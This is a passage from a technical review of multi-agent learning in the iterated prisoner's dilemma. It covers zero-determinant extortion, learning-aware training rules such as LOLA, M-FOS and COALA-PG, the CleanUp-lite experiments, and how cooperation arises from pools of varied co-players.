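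In a large class of prisoner's dilemmas, a learner that keeps improving its payoff against such an extorter always ends at the best payoff available to it, which it gets by cooperating. Chen and Zinger proved this after Press and Dyson saw no sign in simulations of learners getting stuck partway, at a strategy that no small change improves. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, give the condition: the two payoffs from a round in which only one player defects must add up to more than twice the mutual-defection payoff and less than twice the mutual-cooperation payoff. Here they add up to 1, which lies between 0 and 2.

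*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extended the proof to games with discounting. With the payoffs used here, the result holds for discount factors above 0.5, which includes the value of roughly 0.95 common in the experiments.

Without the condition on the payoffs, a naive learner that always defects could have no reason to give in to extortion. For example, if a player who cooperates alone lost 3 instead of 1, Press and Dyson's formula would give a slope of −5/9 for the same extortion factor, so the learner would lose by starting to cooperate.

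Press and Dyson distinguished between a player who simply adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff and one who realises that the extorter might change strategy in response. The second kind of player may refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes experiments in which people often refuse. A naive learner never has a reason to do so because it treats the extorter's policy as fixed.

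### What happens when two extorters meet

Suppose two copies of the extorter with χ = 3 play each other, and both cooperate in the first round. After that, each cooperates with probability 5/7 if the other cooperated in the previous round and never otherwise, so the chance of cooperation falls by a factor of 5/7 every round. By the tenth round it is below 5%. In the long run both earn 0, the only pair of payoffs in which each player gets three times as much as the other.

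These two extorters now defect as steadily as two unconditional defectors, but each would still reward the other for cooperating. The gap between an extorter's chance of cooperating after cooperation (*a*) and after defection (*b*) is 5/7, well above the ½ needed for cooperation to be worthwhile in a long game. Any agent facing an extorter, including the other extorter, therefore gains by cooperating.

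Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give exact payoff slopes for strategies that depend only on the co-player's last move. In this game, the slope of an agent's payoff with respect to either of its own probabilities is 2(*a* − *b*) − 1 times a non-negative factor, where *a* and *b* are the co-player's probabilities. The slope therefore changes sign at the same threshold, *a* − *b* = ½.

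For two identical agents, the slopes on *a* and *b* are in the ratio *b* to 1 − *a*. If both follow these slopes in small steps, (1 − *a*)² + *b*² stays constant, so the extorters with χ = 3 move along a quarter-circle of radius 2/7:

| Stage | *a* | *b* | Gap | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| End | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 |

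At first only *b* rises, because neither agent sees the other cooperate, so *a* has no effect. Once some cooperation appears, *a* rises too. The gap narrows partway through but stays above ½, so both agents keep changing until they cooperate fully.

The agents end up playing generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the co-player cooperates and sometimes cooperates after the co-player defects. This version mirrors the original extortion strategy. If the co-player doesn't fully cooperate, the generous player's payoff falls below the mutual-cooperation payoff by three times as much as the co-player's does.

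An agent that returned to extortion would earn less against this strategy than one that played fairly. The extorter with χ = 3 would earn 0.75 and its opponent 0.25, whereas a fair player would earn 1. Chen and Fu call this kind of strategy "unbending", meaning that an extorter earns less the more it demands from a player who keeps to it.

Both agents in this calculation are naive learners. They reach cooperation because, unlike most such pairs, they start with policies that reward it.

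Extorters can also start out too greedy to reach full cooperation. If χ is above about 4.6, the gap shrinks to ½ on the way, where both slopes vanish and the agents stall. The policy with *a* = 0.64 is just over this limit, so two copies of it would get stuck cooperating in about 40% of rounds.

Biologists had already found that extortion can be an intermediate step towards cooperation. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) modelled populations in which more successful strategies spread. When they excluded strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell at every population size they tried, and large populations almost never reached cooperation.

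In populations of only two players, however, their model led to the lowest possible payoff. Selection in such a small group favours whichever player earns more, and an extorter always earns more than its opponent. Gradient learners respond only to their own payoffs, so two of them training together don't face this obstacle.

### Training the agents

Meulemans and colleagues tested the idea with memory-one policies, each defined by five numbers, for which they could calculate returns and gradients exactly. Against a naive learner, the learning-aware agent maximises its total return over a series of games, as in the meta-game, but the researchers calculate the gradient by differentiating through each of the learner's updates. Against another learning-aware agent, whose policy stays fixed during the series, the agent follows the gradient of its return in a single game.

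When the learning-aware agents trained only against naive learners, they learned to extort them, even if they started from pure defection. In 64 runs, the final policies came close to Press and Dyson's extortion formula with the best-fitting χ and φ, while random policies didn't. An exact match wasn't expected, because the formula assumes a game without discounting and the agents' objective also includes rewards earned while the learner is still changing.

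When two agents that had learned to extort naive learners were then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The same happened when an agent trained against itself. This explains the success of the M-FOS training schedule, which moves gradually from naive learners to self-play. In the early phase, the agents learn policies that reward cooperation, and in the later phase, they get more reward by cooperating.

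The order of training was not essential. Learning-aware agents also came to cooperate with each other when they trained in a mixed pool, against both naive and learning-aware co-players throughout, but they kept defecting against each other when the pool contained only learning-aware agents. Meulemans and colleagues ran both experiments with 32 random seeds.

In the mixed pool, each agent's update is a weighted sum of two gradients:

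- **From naive learners:** The agent earns more later if it rewards their cooperation now, which pulls it away from defection. It earns more still if it returns somewhat less than it receives, which pulls it towards extortion.
- **From learning-aware agents:** These co-players don't change within a series, so the agent cannot profit by teaching them anything. If they already reward cooperation, the agent does best to cooperate, and this pulls it away from extortion.

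As a rough calculation, suppose the naive learners have already learned to cooperate and the other learning-aware agents play tit-for-tat. If an agent switches from tit-for-tat to extortion with χ = 3, its payoff per round rises by 2/7 against the naive learners but falls from 1 to 0 against the other learning-aware agents. The switch raises its average payoff only if naive learners make up more than 7/9 of its partners.

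If the learning-aware agents play the generous strategy instead, the extorter still gets 0.75 from them, and the threshold falls to just under half. Forgiving partners therefore make extortion more attractive. The calculation ignores the time naive learners need to learn, but it shows why the outcome can depend on the mix of agents in the pool.

The failure of the pool without naive learners shows that naive partners supply the incentive to shape other agents' learning, but it doesn't show whether agents with longer memories would need them too. With five-number policies and no naive learners, each "learning-aware" agent's update is just the gradient of its own return against a fixed co-player. This is the naive learning rule, so we would expect the agents to defect for the same reason that ordinary learners do.

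### Why neither mutual defection nor tit-for-tat is stable

Adding naive learners to the pool changes what the agents maximise in training, although unconditional defection is still a best response to itself in the IPD. Meulemans and colleagues calculated the gradient in the mixed pool for an agent that always defects, ignoring any change that would take a probability below 0 or above 1. Only one of the five components was non-zero, the one for the probability of cooperating after the agent had defected and the co-player had cooperated.

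The agent never cooperates, so the outcomes CC and CD never occur, and changing its response to them has no effect. Cooperating in the opening round or after mutual defection would lower the agent's reward without teaching a learner to cooperate, so the best probability of cooperating in those cases is zero. The remaining outcome, DC, occurs whenever a naive learner happens to cooperate, and cooperating in response makes the learner more likely to cooperate again.

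In the simplified example above, an agent that always defects can gain over a series of 100 games by raising its chance of returning cooperation from 0 to 1%. If we add up its average payoffs per round across the games, the extra cooperation takes 0.03 off the total, but the learner gives up cooperation slightly more slowly in response, which adds 0.11.

Learning-aware co-players who always defect don't counteract this incentive. They never cooperate, so DC never occurs against them, and the agent loses nothing by being ready to reward cooperation. Any share of naive learners above zero is therefore enough to break the equilibrium, at least when gradients are exact. With sampled games, a very small share might produce a signal too weak to detect.

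In a test of this explanation, agents started with only about a 1% chance of cooperating in any situation. They quickly learned to shape the naive learners, but took longer to cooperate fully with each other. The naive learners gave them no incentive to open with cooperation, and the other learning-aware agents provided one only after they had begun to reward cooperation. The agents' opening moves then changed, and their payoffs against each other rose abruptly.

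Strict tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed pool either. When Meulemans and colleagues started the agents with tit-for-tat, the agents moved to slightly different policies that taught naive learners to cooperate more quickly over 20 learning steps. The learning-aware agents still cooperated with each other. Two agents that open with cooperation and always cooperate after mutual cooperation (CC) never encounter any other outcome, so they can adjust their probabilities of cooperating after the other three outcomes to suit the naive learners without reducing each other's rewards.

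Each of these tests used eight random seeds. They show that agents leave both starting points and end up cooperating, but not that the policies they reach are the only stable ones.

### Why LOLA agents cooperated

The same account explains why two LOLA agents cooperate. Each agent imagines its co-player as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. If the agent looks only a step or two ahead, the imagined learner stays close to the real co-player. The same calculation therefore gives the agent an incentive both to shape a learner and to respond well to another shaper.

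With a longer look-ahead, the imagined learner moves far from the real co-player and gives in to extortion. Each agent then no longer has an incentive to respond to its co-player's actual policy, and both try to extort each other.

Meulemans and colleagues tested this using exact gradients and a later version of LOLA, with look-aheads of up to 20 steps. Pairs of agents with a short look-ahead cooperated, while pairs with a long one earned little. To find out why, the researchers froze a policy trained with a 20-step look-ahead and trained a new, randomly initialised naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, whereas it would have learned to defect against an unconditional defector. The low payoffs between LOLA agents therefore came from mutual extortion.

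The researchers then restored the missing incentive by adding the plain gradient that naive learners use, which is the gradient of the agent's return against the real co-player. This improved the results for long look-aheads. None of the plain gradient was needed for look-aheads of one or two steps, but it made up a quarter of the update for three steps and three-fifths for 20.

The short horizon that made LOLA easy for M-FOS to exploit thus also allowed two LOLA agents to cooperate. A longer horizon makes an agent better at influencing a naive learner, but two equally far-sighted agents can do worse unless their training also accounts for each other's current behavior.

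### How much the explanation assumes

The theorem about learners giving in to extortion applies to exact zero-determinant strategies, but the trained agents only approximate them. Mirani and McAvoy found that a learner facing other memory-one strategies can get stuck at a suboptimal strategy, even when the payoffs meet the theorem's condition. Noise in learning or in the players' moves helped with some of these failures. The experiments by Meulemans and colleagues suggest that approximate strategies can still make learners give in, but they cover only one set of payoffs.

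Meulemans and colleagues conclude that far-sighted learners cooperate fully only when short-sighted learners are present. Wolfe and Plotkin show that selfish learners can also come to cooperate in other ways. They simulated 2,500 learners without foresight, each following the gradient of its own average payoff against the whole population. When everyone learned at the same rate, the population ended up defecting, but when learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it reached generous tit-for-tat and payoffs close to the best possible.

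In those simulations, every population first became unforgiving. The slow learners had not yet changed their policies much, so they still rewarded cooperation, which could make cooperating worthwhile for everyone else. In the mixed pool, naive learners similarly give learning-aware agents a reason to keep rewarding cooperation. In both cases, variety among the learners preserves the incentive to cooperate long enough for cooperation to become established. But Wolfe and Plotkin studied large populations in which everyone plays everyone, so their result doesn't show that two agents with different learning rates would cooperate.

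Like LOLA, the analysis by Meulemans and colleagues requires the co-player's parameters. It also requires an exact formula for the returns, which exists only for simple games. The analysis covers two players at a time. It gives the naive learners a fixed role, although Weis and colleagues later proposed that an agent adapting in context could fill that role itself.

An agent with a memory-one policy, which consists of five numbers, cannot tell a naive learner from a learning-aware one. It has to use the same policy against both, so the cooperation in the mixed pool is partly a compromise between them. An agent that remembered earlier games could work out which kind it was facing, then extort naive learners and cooperate with agents like itself.

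## How is a long-memory sequence model trained by gradient to influence learners?

Meulemans and colleagues then built agents with this kind of memory. Each agent uses a recurrent network instead of a five-number policy, and the network's memory covers the whole meta-episode. The agents learn from sampled games rather than exact gradients, as agents must in most environments.

Shaper also had a long memory but was trained with evolution strategies. The new training rule, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), differs from a standard policy gradient in how it handles co-players that learn from many games at once.

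### Why one action affects many games

Chance strongly affects any single game, so the naive learners in these experiments average over a batch of games before each update. In the IPD, each learner plays 16 games in parallel against the same agent. When the games end, the learner updates its weights and 16 new games begin. A meta-episode consists of 16 parallel series of games, all against one co-player that changes between batches.

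At first, an action by the agent affects only the game in which it occurs. After the learner's update, it affects all 16 series, because the learner plays every game with the same new weights. This effect is small because the learner averages over 16 games. If the agent changes its behaviour in only one, the learner's update shifts about a sixteenth as far as it would if the agent made the same change in all 16.

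Meulemans and colleagues redefined the meta-game so that its state covers all the games in progress as well as the learner's current weights. They played the 16 games with 16 copies of a single network, although one large policy could in principle have chosen all 16 moves together. Each copy sees only its own game, so it has no information about the other 15 from which the learner is learning. This design lets the same network also play a single game against another learning-aware agent.

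### The COALA-PG formula

The agent's objective *J* is its total reward over the meta-episode, averaged over the *B* parallel series. For each action, a policy gradient takes the change in weights that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the reward that follows, which here is everything the agent earns from then on, averaged over all the series.

Part of this reward cannot depend on the action. Until the learner updates, nothing that happens in one game can affect the others. The remaining rewards in those other games only add noise, which averages out to zero, so the researchers drop them. This leaves

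∇*J* = E[ Σ ∇ log π(*a* | *h*) · (*R*/*B* + *L*) ].

The sum runs over every action *a* in every series, *h* is the history that the network has seen in that series, and E is the average over many meta-episodes. The two rewards are:

- ***R*:** what the agent earns in the rest of the current game, in the same series as the action.
- ***L*:** what the agent earns in all later games, averaged over the *B* series.

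The formula sums these terms over the batch instead of averaging them. Each action's influence on the learner shrinks in proportion to 1/*B*, where *B* is the batch size, so averaging would make the learning signal vanish in very large batches. Summing the *B* small influences keeps the signal from shrinking as the batch grows.

COALA-PG uses trial and error to estimate how the agent's play affects the co-player's next update, which LOLA calculates. The agent's moves are partly random, so the co-player trains on somewhat different games each time, and the agent's later rewards show which differences were useful. COALA-PG therefore does not need second derivatives, the co-player's parameters, or its learning rule.

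COALA-PG is closely related to LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues proved that it follows the gradient of a LOLA-like objective if the agent ignores earlier games and the naive learners start with the current parameters of the other learning-aware agents. But LOLA assumes that the co-player takes exact gradient steps, while COALA-PG allows for noisy ones. LOLA also counts only the return after the last simulated update, while COALA-PG counts the returns along the way. The researchers acknowledge that LOLA can extract more detailed information when its model of the co-player is accurate, but that detail can do harm when the model is inaccurate.

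Sampled policy gradients are very noisy, so the agent also learns to predict its future reward and adjusts its weights according to how much the actual reward differs from the prediction. Predicting *R*/*B* + *L* directly would be awkward, because with a large batch the current game would barely affect the target. The researchers instead trained the network to predict the undivided return and applied the factor 1/*B* afterwards. The same predictor works against both naive and learning-aware co-players.

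### What happens without the division by *B*

Lu and colleagues did not explain how M-FOS should treat a learner's batch, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed its update from the published code. This update is the same as COALA-PG's except that it uses *R* + *L* instead of *R*/*B* + *L*. With *B* = 16, the current game therefore counts sixteen times as much as it should relative to later games.

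They also tested a "batch-unaware" gradient, which applies a standard policy gradient to each series separately. It multiplies each action's term by the agent's later reward in that series alone, then averages over the batch.

Suppose that rewarding a learner's cooperation costs the agent 1 point in the current game. If the agent does this in all 16 games, the learner becomes more cooperative, and the agent earns 4 more points in each series over the later games. The true net gain is 3 points per series. An agent that does it in only one game pays the same cost there, but gains only 4/16, or ¼ of a point, in the later games of each series. Leaving aside any change in the agent's own later behaviour, the three rules give the following signals, where a positive number makes the action more likely:

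| Training rule | Signal from one game | Signal from all 16 games |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −1/16 + 1/4 = +3/16 | +3 |
| M-FOS | −1 + 1/4 = −3/4 | −12 |
| Batch-unaware | −1 + 1/4 = −3/4 | −3/4 |

COALA-PG recovers the true gain of 3. The other two rules push the agent away from a profitable action and differ only in scale. Under M-FOS, the agent would learn to accept the earlier loss only if the later gain exceeded 16 points, rather than 1. A larger batch gives the learner a more reliable update but makes this bias worse. With a batch of one game, all three rules are identical.

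The researchers checked this in the IPD by comparing the part of the gradient that comes from later games with the part that comes from the current game. The two were in balance under COALA-PG, while under the other rules the signal from later games almost disappeared. (One sentence in their results section suggests that M-FOS gives too much weight to future games, but their equations and this measurement show the opposite.)

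### The iterated prisoner's dilemma with long memory

The main IPD experiment used a tiny version of Hawk, a recurrent network whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. It had a single block 32 units wide. Each game lasted 10 rounds and each meta-episode 20 games, so an agent could draw on up to 200 rounds of experience. The naive learners had the same kind of network, but their memory covered only the current game.

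The researchers first trained an agent only against naive learners. They then trained four learning-aware agents in a mixed pool, where each co-player had a 75% chance of being naive and was otherwise one of the other three agents. No agent received information about its co-player's identity. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds. They tuned the settings for each method separately, and in the IPD every method ended up with the same settings.

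Against naive learners alone, COALA-PG agents learned extortion and earned considerably more than agents trained with the baselines. They got the learners to cooperate early in the meta-episode, then exploited that cooperation near the end, when few games remained in which the learners' reaction could hurt them. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less. The batch-unaware gradient gave the same result as M-FOS, as the example above would suggest.

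In the mixed pool, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. Unlike agents with five-number policies, they could treat the two kinds of co-player differently. When trained with the M-FOS rule or the batch-unaware gradient, the same network learned to defect. LOLA, with its usual access to the co-player's parameters, also produced cooperation between agents with these networks.

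Without naive learners in the pool, COALA-PG agents no longer cooperated, so in this set-up agents with longer memories needed naive partners too.

The agents must have used the history to tell the two kinds of co-player apart, since they had no other information, but they may not have recognised that a co-player was learning. In the IPD, the naive learners started from a fixed set of ten networks, and the researchers set the final layer of every new network to zero, which makes it choose its moves at random. An agent might therefore have identified a naive learner by its random moves in the first game. Meulemans and colleagues do not report a test of whether the agents detected learning or only these random moves.

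The comparison with M-FOS is between update rules, since the researchers used the same single network for both M-FOS and COALA-PG. They used one network because Khan and colleagues had found that it worked better than two. The M-FOS successes in the IPD described earlier involved five-number policies and exact returns, so there was no batch of sampled games to cause the bias.

In a further experiment, COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained against each other, and both also trained against naive learners. The two kinds of learning-aware agent cooperated, with average rewards of 0.850 for COALA-PG and 0.853 for M-FOS, where full cooperation gives 1. M-FOS agents had ended up defecting when they trained with naive learners and other M-FOS agents. An agent trained with the biased M-FOS rule can therefore learn to cooperate if its partner rewards cooperation.

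So far, only half of these IPD results have independent support. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from its description because no code was available. Their version learned to shape naive learners faster than the original did, with returns of 1.38 and 1.40 against a pass mark of 0.40. But it did not reproduce the cooperation in the mixed pool, scoring 0.035 on a separate scale where the pass mark was 0.5. They had made fewer weight updates per batch of data than the original, but restoring the original number did not help.

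A failed reconstruction doesn't show that the original result was wrong, since the written description may omit an important detail. But the mixed-pool result is the one that supports the explanation of how cooperation arises, and for sequence models the evidence for it comes only from the original five seeds.

### CleanUp-lite

An agent in the IPD cooperates by choosing a single action. To test cooperation that takes a series of coordinated moves, Meulemans and colleagues adapted Clean Up, a game from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent environments. Their version, CleanUp-lite, has two players on a 5-by-4 grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other.

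A player earns 1 point for each apple it picks and nothing for anything else. The probability that a new apple appears in a given step depends on how many patches of dirt are in the river:

| Patches of dirt | Probability of a new apple |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 or more | 0 |

Each game starts with three patches of dirt and no apples, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans. A player removes a patch by walking onto it, and new dirt appears about once every three steps. Both players benefit from a clean river, but the one who cleans it has less time to pick apples, so each would prefer that the other clean.

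Players can also "zap" each other. A zap works nine times out of ten if the target is within two cells, and it freezes the target for five steps. A player might use this to punish a free-rider or to get rid of a competitor for the apples.

The researchers measured the players' rewards, how often they zapped each other and how evenly they divided the cleaning. They used five seeds and again trained agents both against naive learners alone and in a mixed pool.

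Against naive learners alone, COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the M-FOS rule or the batch-unaware gradient. The learners zapped the COALA-PG agents less. They also spent more time cleaning than the COALA-PG agents did, although this difference was smaller than with the other methods. The river was cleaner and there were more apples.

The naive learners also earned more with COALA-PG agents than with the others. This suggests that COALA-PG agents were not winning just by keeping their co-players from learning, as skilled agents can in the Coin Game.

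In the mixed pool, COALA-PG agents again earned more with each other than agents trained under the other two rules did. They shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped less as training went on. Averaged over a meta-episode, they zapped less than in the runs with only naive co-players. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents were discouraging each other from zapping.

Naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch in this game, so when they were the only co-players, the researchers gave them a fixed set of starting weights and 100 games of 64 steps in which to learn. In the mixed pool, a meta-episode had only five games, and each naive learner started as a copy of one of the learning-aware agents at that point in training. It was therefore already competent, but it kept no memory of earlier games and updated its weights after each one.

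This makes the mixed-pool result harder to interpret. A copy that updates only four times before the last game may stay quite similar to the agent it came from. If so, the other agents may have had reason both to shape it as a learner and to cooperate with it as a peer, as with the imagined learner in LOLA with a short look-ahead. The researchers do not report what happens in this game without naive learners, so the only evidence that sequence models trained with COALA-PG need naive partners to cooperate comes from the IPD.

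Training also required a lot of experience. At the published settings, each learning-aware agent played about 1.2 billion rounds in the IPD and took about 315 billion steps in CleanUp-lite. In the experiments, COALA-PG learned better than two other policy-gradient rules. The experiments did not include evolution strategies, so they don't show whether COALA-PG needs less experience than Shaper.

### How plain is this training?

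The agents maximise only their own reward. They get no bonus for cooperating or for changing a co-player's behaviour, and unlike LOLA's, their update has no explicit shaping term. The factor 1/*B* and the averaging over later games come from correctly deriving the gradient of the total reward.

One important choice left to the designer is how often each agent updates. Learning-aware agents update only after a whole meta-episode, so they can observe a naive learner change while their own weights stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues did not test COALA-PG against LOLA because LOLA agents update as often as naive learners do. A COALA-PG agent could therefore observe many LOLA agents learn from start to finish, while they would never see it update. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA under these conditions, which suggests that an agent can gain a lot just by updating less often than its co-players.

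The designer also chooses which gradient to apply for each kind of co-player. Agents facing naive learners are trained with the COALA-PG formula. Agents facing other learning-aware agents are trained with the standard policy gradient, which is correct there because no agent's weights change during the meta-episode, so the parallel series are independent. The training program therefore needs a label for each co-player's kind, though the network never receives it. In CleanUp-lite, the program also used these labels to adjust separately, for each kind of co-player, its estimates of how good each action was, which the researchers had found helpful.

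Applying the COALA-PG formula also requires information about which games went into the same update and when that update took place. This is much less information than LOLA requires, and a designer who runs all the agents can easily supply it. An agent that met unfamiliar learners outside the laboratory would usually have no way to get it.

The choice of gradient changed the outcome. The batch-unaware agents, which used the standard policy gradient against every co-player, ended up defecting even though they had the same network, pool and reward. This does not show that training for reward alone cannot produce cooperation, because the standard gradient is wrong in this set-up. It treats the parallel games as independent, although they all feed into the same learner's update. The problem would not arise if no co-players updated during the meta-episode.

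The experiments also tested only one mix of the two kinds of co-player, with 75% naive learners. The researchers do not report how far this share could change before cooperation broke down.

Weis and colleagues, including Meulemans and two coauthors from this work, later trained agents without these arrangements. They trained every sequence model with the same rule and filled the rest of the pool with co-players that never learn.

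## Does plain training against a varied pool produce cooperation without any shaping machinery?

Weis and colleagues at Google reported in February 2026 that plain training against a varied pool does produce cooperation, at least in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Their agents learned to cooperate with each other while maximising only their own reward. Agents that were told whom they were facing, or that trained only against each other, ended up defecting.

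### The pool

Each game is an IPD of 100 rounds with the payoffs used above. A learning agent is a recurrent network that chooses each move from the full history of the game so far. It plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy. The researchers draw each fixed policy's five cooperation probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agents aren't told which kind of co-player they have, so they can find out only from its moves.

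The fixed policies react to the last round but never learn, unlike the naive learners in the mixed pool of Meulemans and colleagues. The two IPD experiments with recurrent networks differ in several ways:

| | Pool with naive learners | Pool with fixed policies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-shaping co-players | 75% | 50% |
| Do these co-players learn? | Yes, between games | No |
| Period over which an agent maximises reward | 20 games of 10 rounds | One game of 100 rounds |
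| Update rule | Depends on the kind of co-player | Same for every co-player |

In the new experiment, an agent's objective covers only the current game, so the agent gets no credit for how its play changes the weights its co-player will use in later games. LOLA calculates that effect, and M-FOS and COALA-PG learn to exploit it. An agent in this pool can learn to influence its co-players only within a single game, by changing the history they react to.

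No agent's weights change during a game, so the standard policy gradient is correct here for the co-players as they currently are, unlike in the COALA-PG experiments, where it was wrong for the naive learners. The learning agents still update between games, so each one's environment drifts during training. Neither of the training methods that Weis and colleagues used corrects for this drift.

Agents do not learn cooperation from the fixed policies' example. These policies are drawn at random in a way that favors neither cooperation nor defection, so on average they cooperate half the time against any preset sequence of moves. An agent that always defects averages 1 point per round against them, the same as under full mutual cooperation, while an agent that always cooperates averages 0.

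Some of the random policies reward cooperation. Among policies that react only to the other player's last move, about 12% reward it strongly enough to make cooperating worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.99, which Weis and colleagues used for one of their methods. An agent can profit by identifying these co-players and cooperating with them, while defecting against most of the others. But if it carried its usual behaviour over to games with other learning agents, it would mostly defect there too.

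### Two training methods

One method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard form of policy-gradient learning. The network has two outputs, the probability of each move and an estimate *V* of the reward still to come. After each move, the method compares what happened with what the network had expected:

*A* = *r* + γ*V*(after the move) − *V*(before the move),

where *r* is the reward from that round. If *A* is positive, the update makes the move more likely in similar situations. In practice, the researchers combine these comparisons over many rounds. The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, with a running summary of 128 numbers.

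Each A2C agent learns from its own games and treats its co-players as part of the environment, so it is a naive learner by the definition used earlier. Unlike the naive learners that ended up defecting, it remembers the whole game and trains against a wider range of co-players.

The other method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is new. It trains a GRU of the same size to predict the agent's observations, rewards and own moves as a game unfolds. The idea comes from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical framework for agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment.

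A PPI agent chooses its moves by adjusting its prediction of what it will do. After a history *h*, it plays action *a* with probability

π(*a* | *h*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *h*) · exp(β*Q*(*h*, *a*)).

Here *p* is the network's prediction of the agent's own move, *Q* is the estimated value of that move, and β controls how strongly the value affects the choice. The ∝ means the agent rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1.

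The agent estimates *Q* for a move by using its network to simulate the next 15 rounds as if it had made that move, including both players' moves and the rewards. It repeats this and averages the total reward. Because the network has learned how co-players tend to respond, the estimate can include the move's effect on the co-player's later behaviour.

The formula balances higher reward against staying close to the prediction. It gives the policy that maximises average *Q* minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the prediction. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An older algorithm, Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation, makes the same trade-off but usually learns its values with a separate network.

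PPI training runs for 30 phases. In each phase, the researchers reset the network to random weights and train it to predict all the games collected so far. The agent then plays 20,000 new games using the adjusted probabilities, and these games are added to the collection. The next network learns to predict the improved choices as its own, and the agent adjusts the new predictions again. Reward affects the agent's behaviour only through this adjustment, because the network is trained purely on prediction.

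Before the first phase, the network learns from 200,000 games between pairs of random memory-one policies. These games still make up about a quarter of the collection in the last phase. A PPI agent therefore starts the first phase having already practiced predicting varied players from their moves, whereas an A2C agent has to learn this while learning to earn reward.

The published value of β, 0.01, is surprisingly low. If the network predicts a 50% chance of cooperating, and it scores 5 points more in the simulated games after cooperating than after defecting, the adjustment raises that chance to only 51.2%. Thirty successive adjustments would raise it to about 82%, and training on old games slows the change further.

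Small adjustments could also build up within a game, because the network's predictions depend partly on the agent's own earlier moves. Even so, anyone repeating the experiment should check whether 0.01 is β or its inverse. If it is the inverse, β is 100 and the adjustment is far stronger.

PPI seems to need far fewer games than A2C. Weis and colleagues examined both methods before the agents had settled into their final behaviour. By then, PPI had used 360,000 games, including pretraining. A2C had made 70,000 updates with a batch size of 4,096, or about 287 million games if the batches consist of whole games. But PPI simulates many rounds inside its network, so the difference in computation may be much smaller.

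### Both methods lead to cooperation

Weis and colleagues ran the main experiment with ten random seeds. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both A2C and PPI. They present this result as training curves, without a table of final scores.

The agents learned to treat co-players differently within a single game, using only the game's history, rather than to cooperate unconditionally. In games recorded partway through training, they defected often once they had identified a co-player as a fixed policy unlike tit-for-tat.

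The researchers explain the cooperation with the mechanism Meulemans and colleagues had proposed, except that agents adapting within a game replace the naive learners. They tested each step of this explanation separately.

The A2C result matters more for the question of plain training. PPI is a new algorithm with a built-in simulator and extensive pretraining, and its success could depend on either. A2C, a standard method in use for years, produced cooperation without a co-player model, pretraining or a special gradient.

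### Taking away the need to infer

Weis and colleagues then ran two ablations, each removing one ingredient to see whether the result depended on it. In both, the agents ended up in mutual defection, whether trained with A2C or PPI.

In one experiment, each agent trained against a single other learning agent, with no fixed policies in the pool. At any point in training, that co-player behaved much the same from game to game, so the agent didn't need to work out whom it was facing. Both agents learned to defect, as ordinary learners usually do.

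In the PPI version of this ablation, the researchers removed the varied co-players and also replaced the pretraining games between random policies with sequences of purely random moves. This took away the agents' practice in predicting responsive players too, so the result doesn't show which loss mattered. The A2C version doesn't have this problem.

In the other ablation, the fixed policies stayed in the pool, but each agent received a description of its co-player at the start of the game. For a fixed policy, the description was ten numbers, the logarithms of its probabilities of cooperating and defecting in each of the five situations. For another learning agent, all ten numbers were zero. No fixed policy could have that description, because a logarithm of zero means a probability of one, and a policy can't be certain both to cooperate and to defect.

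With these labels, an agent can work out the best reply to a fixed policy before the first move, without learning anything during the game. It can also play differently against other learning agents, using a strategy learned only from games against them, so the fixed policies need not affect how it plays those games. In both ablations, the learning agents are therefore like two ordinary learners training against each other.

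Weis and colleagues conclude that the need to infer the co-player's policy is critical for cooperation. But the labels reveal both which kind of co-player the agent faces and exactly how a fixed policy will behave. Without labels, an agent has to learn within the game and also has to open the same way against everyone. Either requirement could explain the cooperation.

An experiment could separate them by telling agents only whether the co-player is fixed or learning. The agents would still have to infer the behaviour of each fixed policy, but they could treat other learning agents differently starting in the first round. The researchers don't report such a test. They also don't report using the same pool to train agents that remember only the last round, which would show whether cooperation here requires a long memory.

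Labels have reduced cooperation in at least one other experiment, though probably for a different reason. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents with deep Q-learning (Q-learning with neural networks). The agents chose their partners for the prisoner's dilemma and saw some of each partner's past actions. When they saw only the last action, adding the partner's identity cut mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. When they saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation was above 50%, and identity no longer had a statistically significant effect.

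Son and colleagues attribute the effect to partner selection. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it only has to learn to exploit the partners it picks. A cooperator attracts many partners and must learn separately to retaliate against each one that defects. The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment don't choose their partners, and they see the entire game, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

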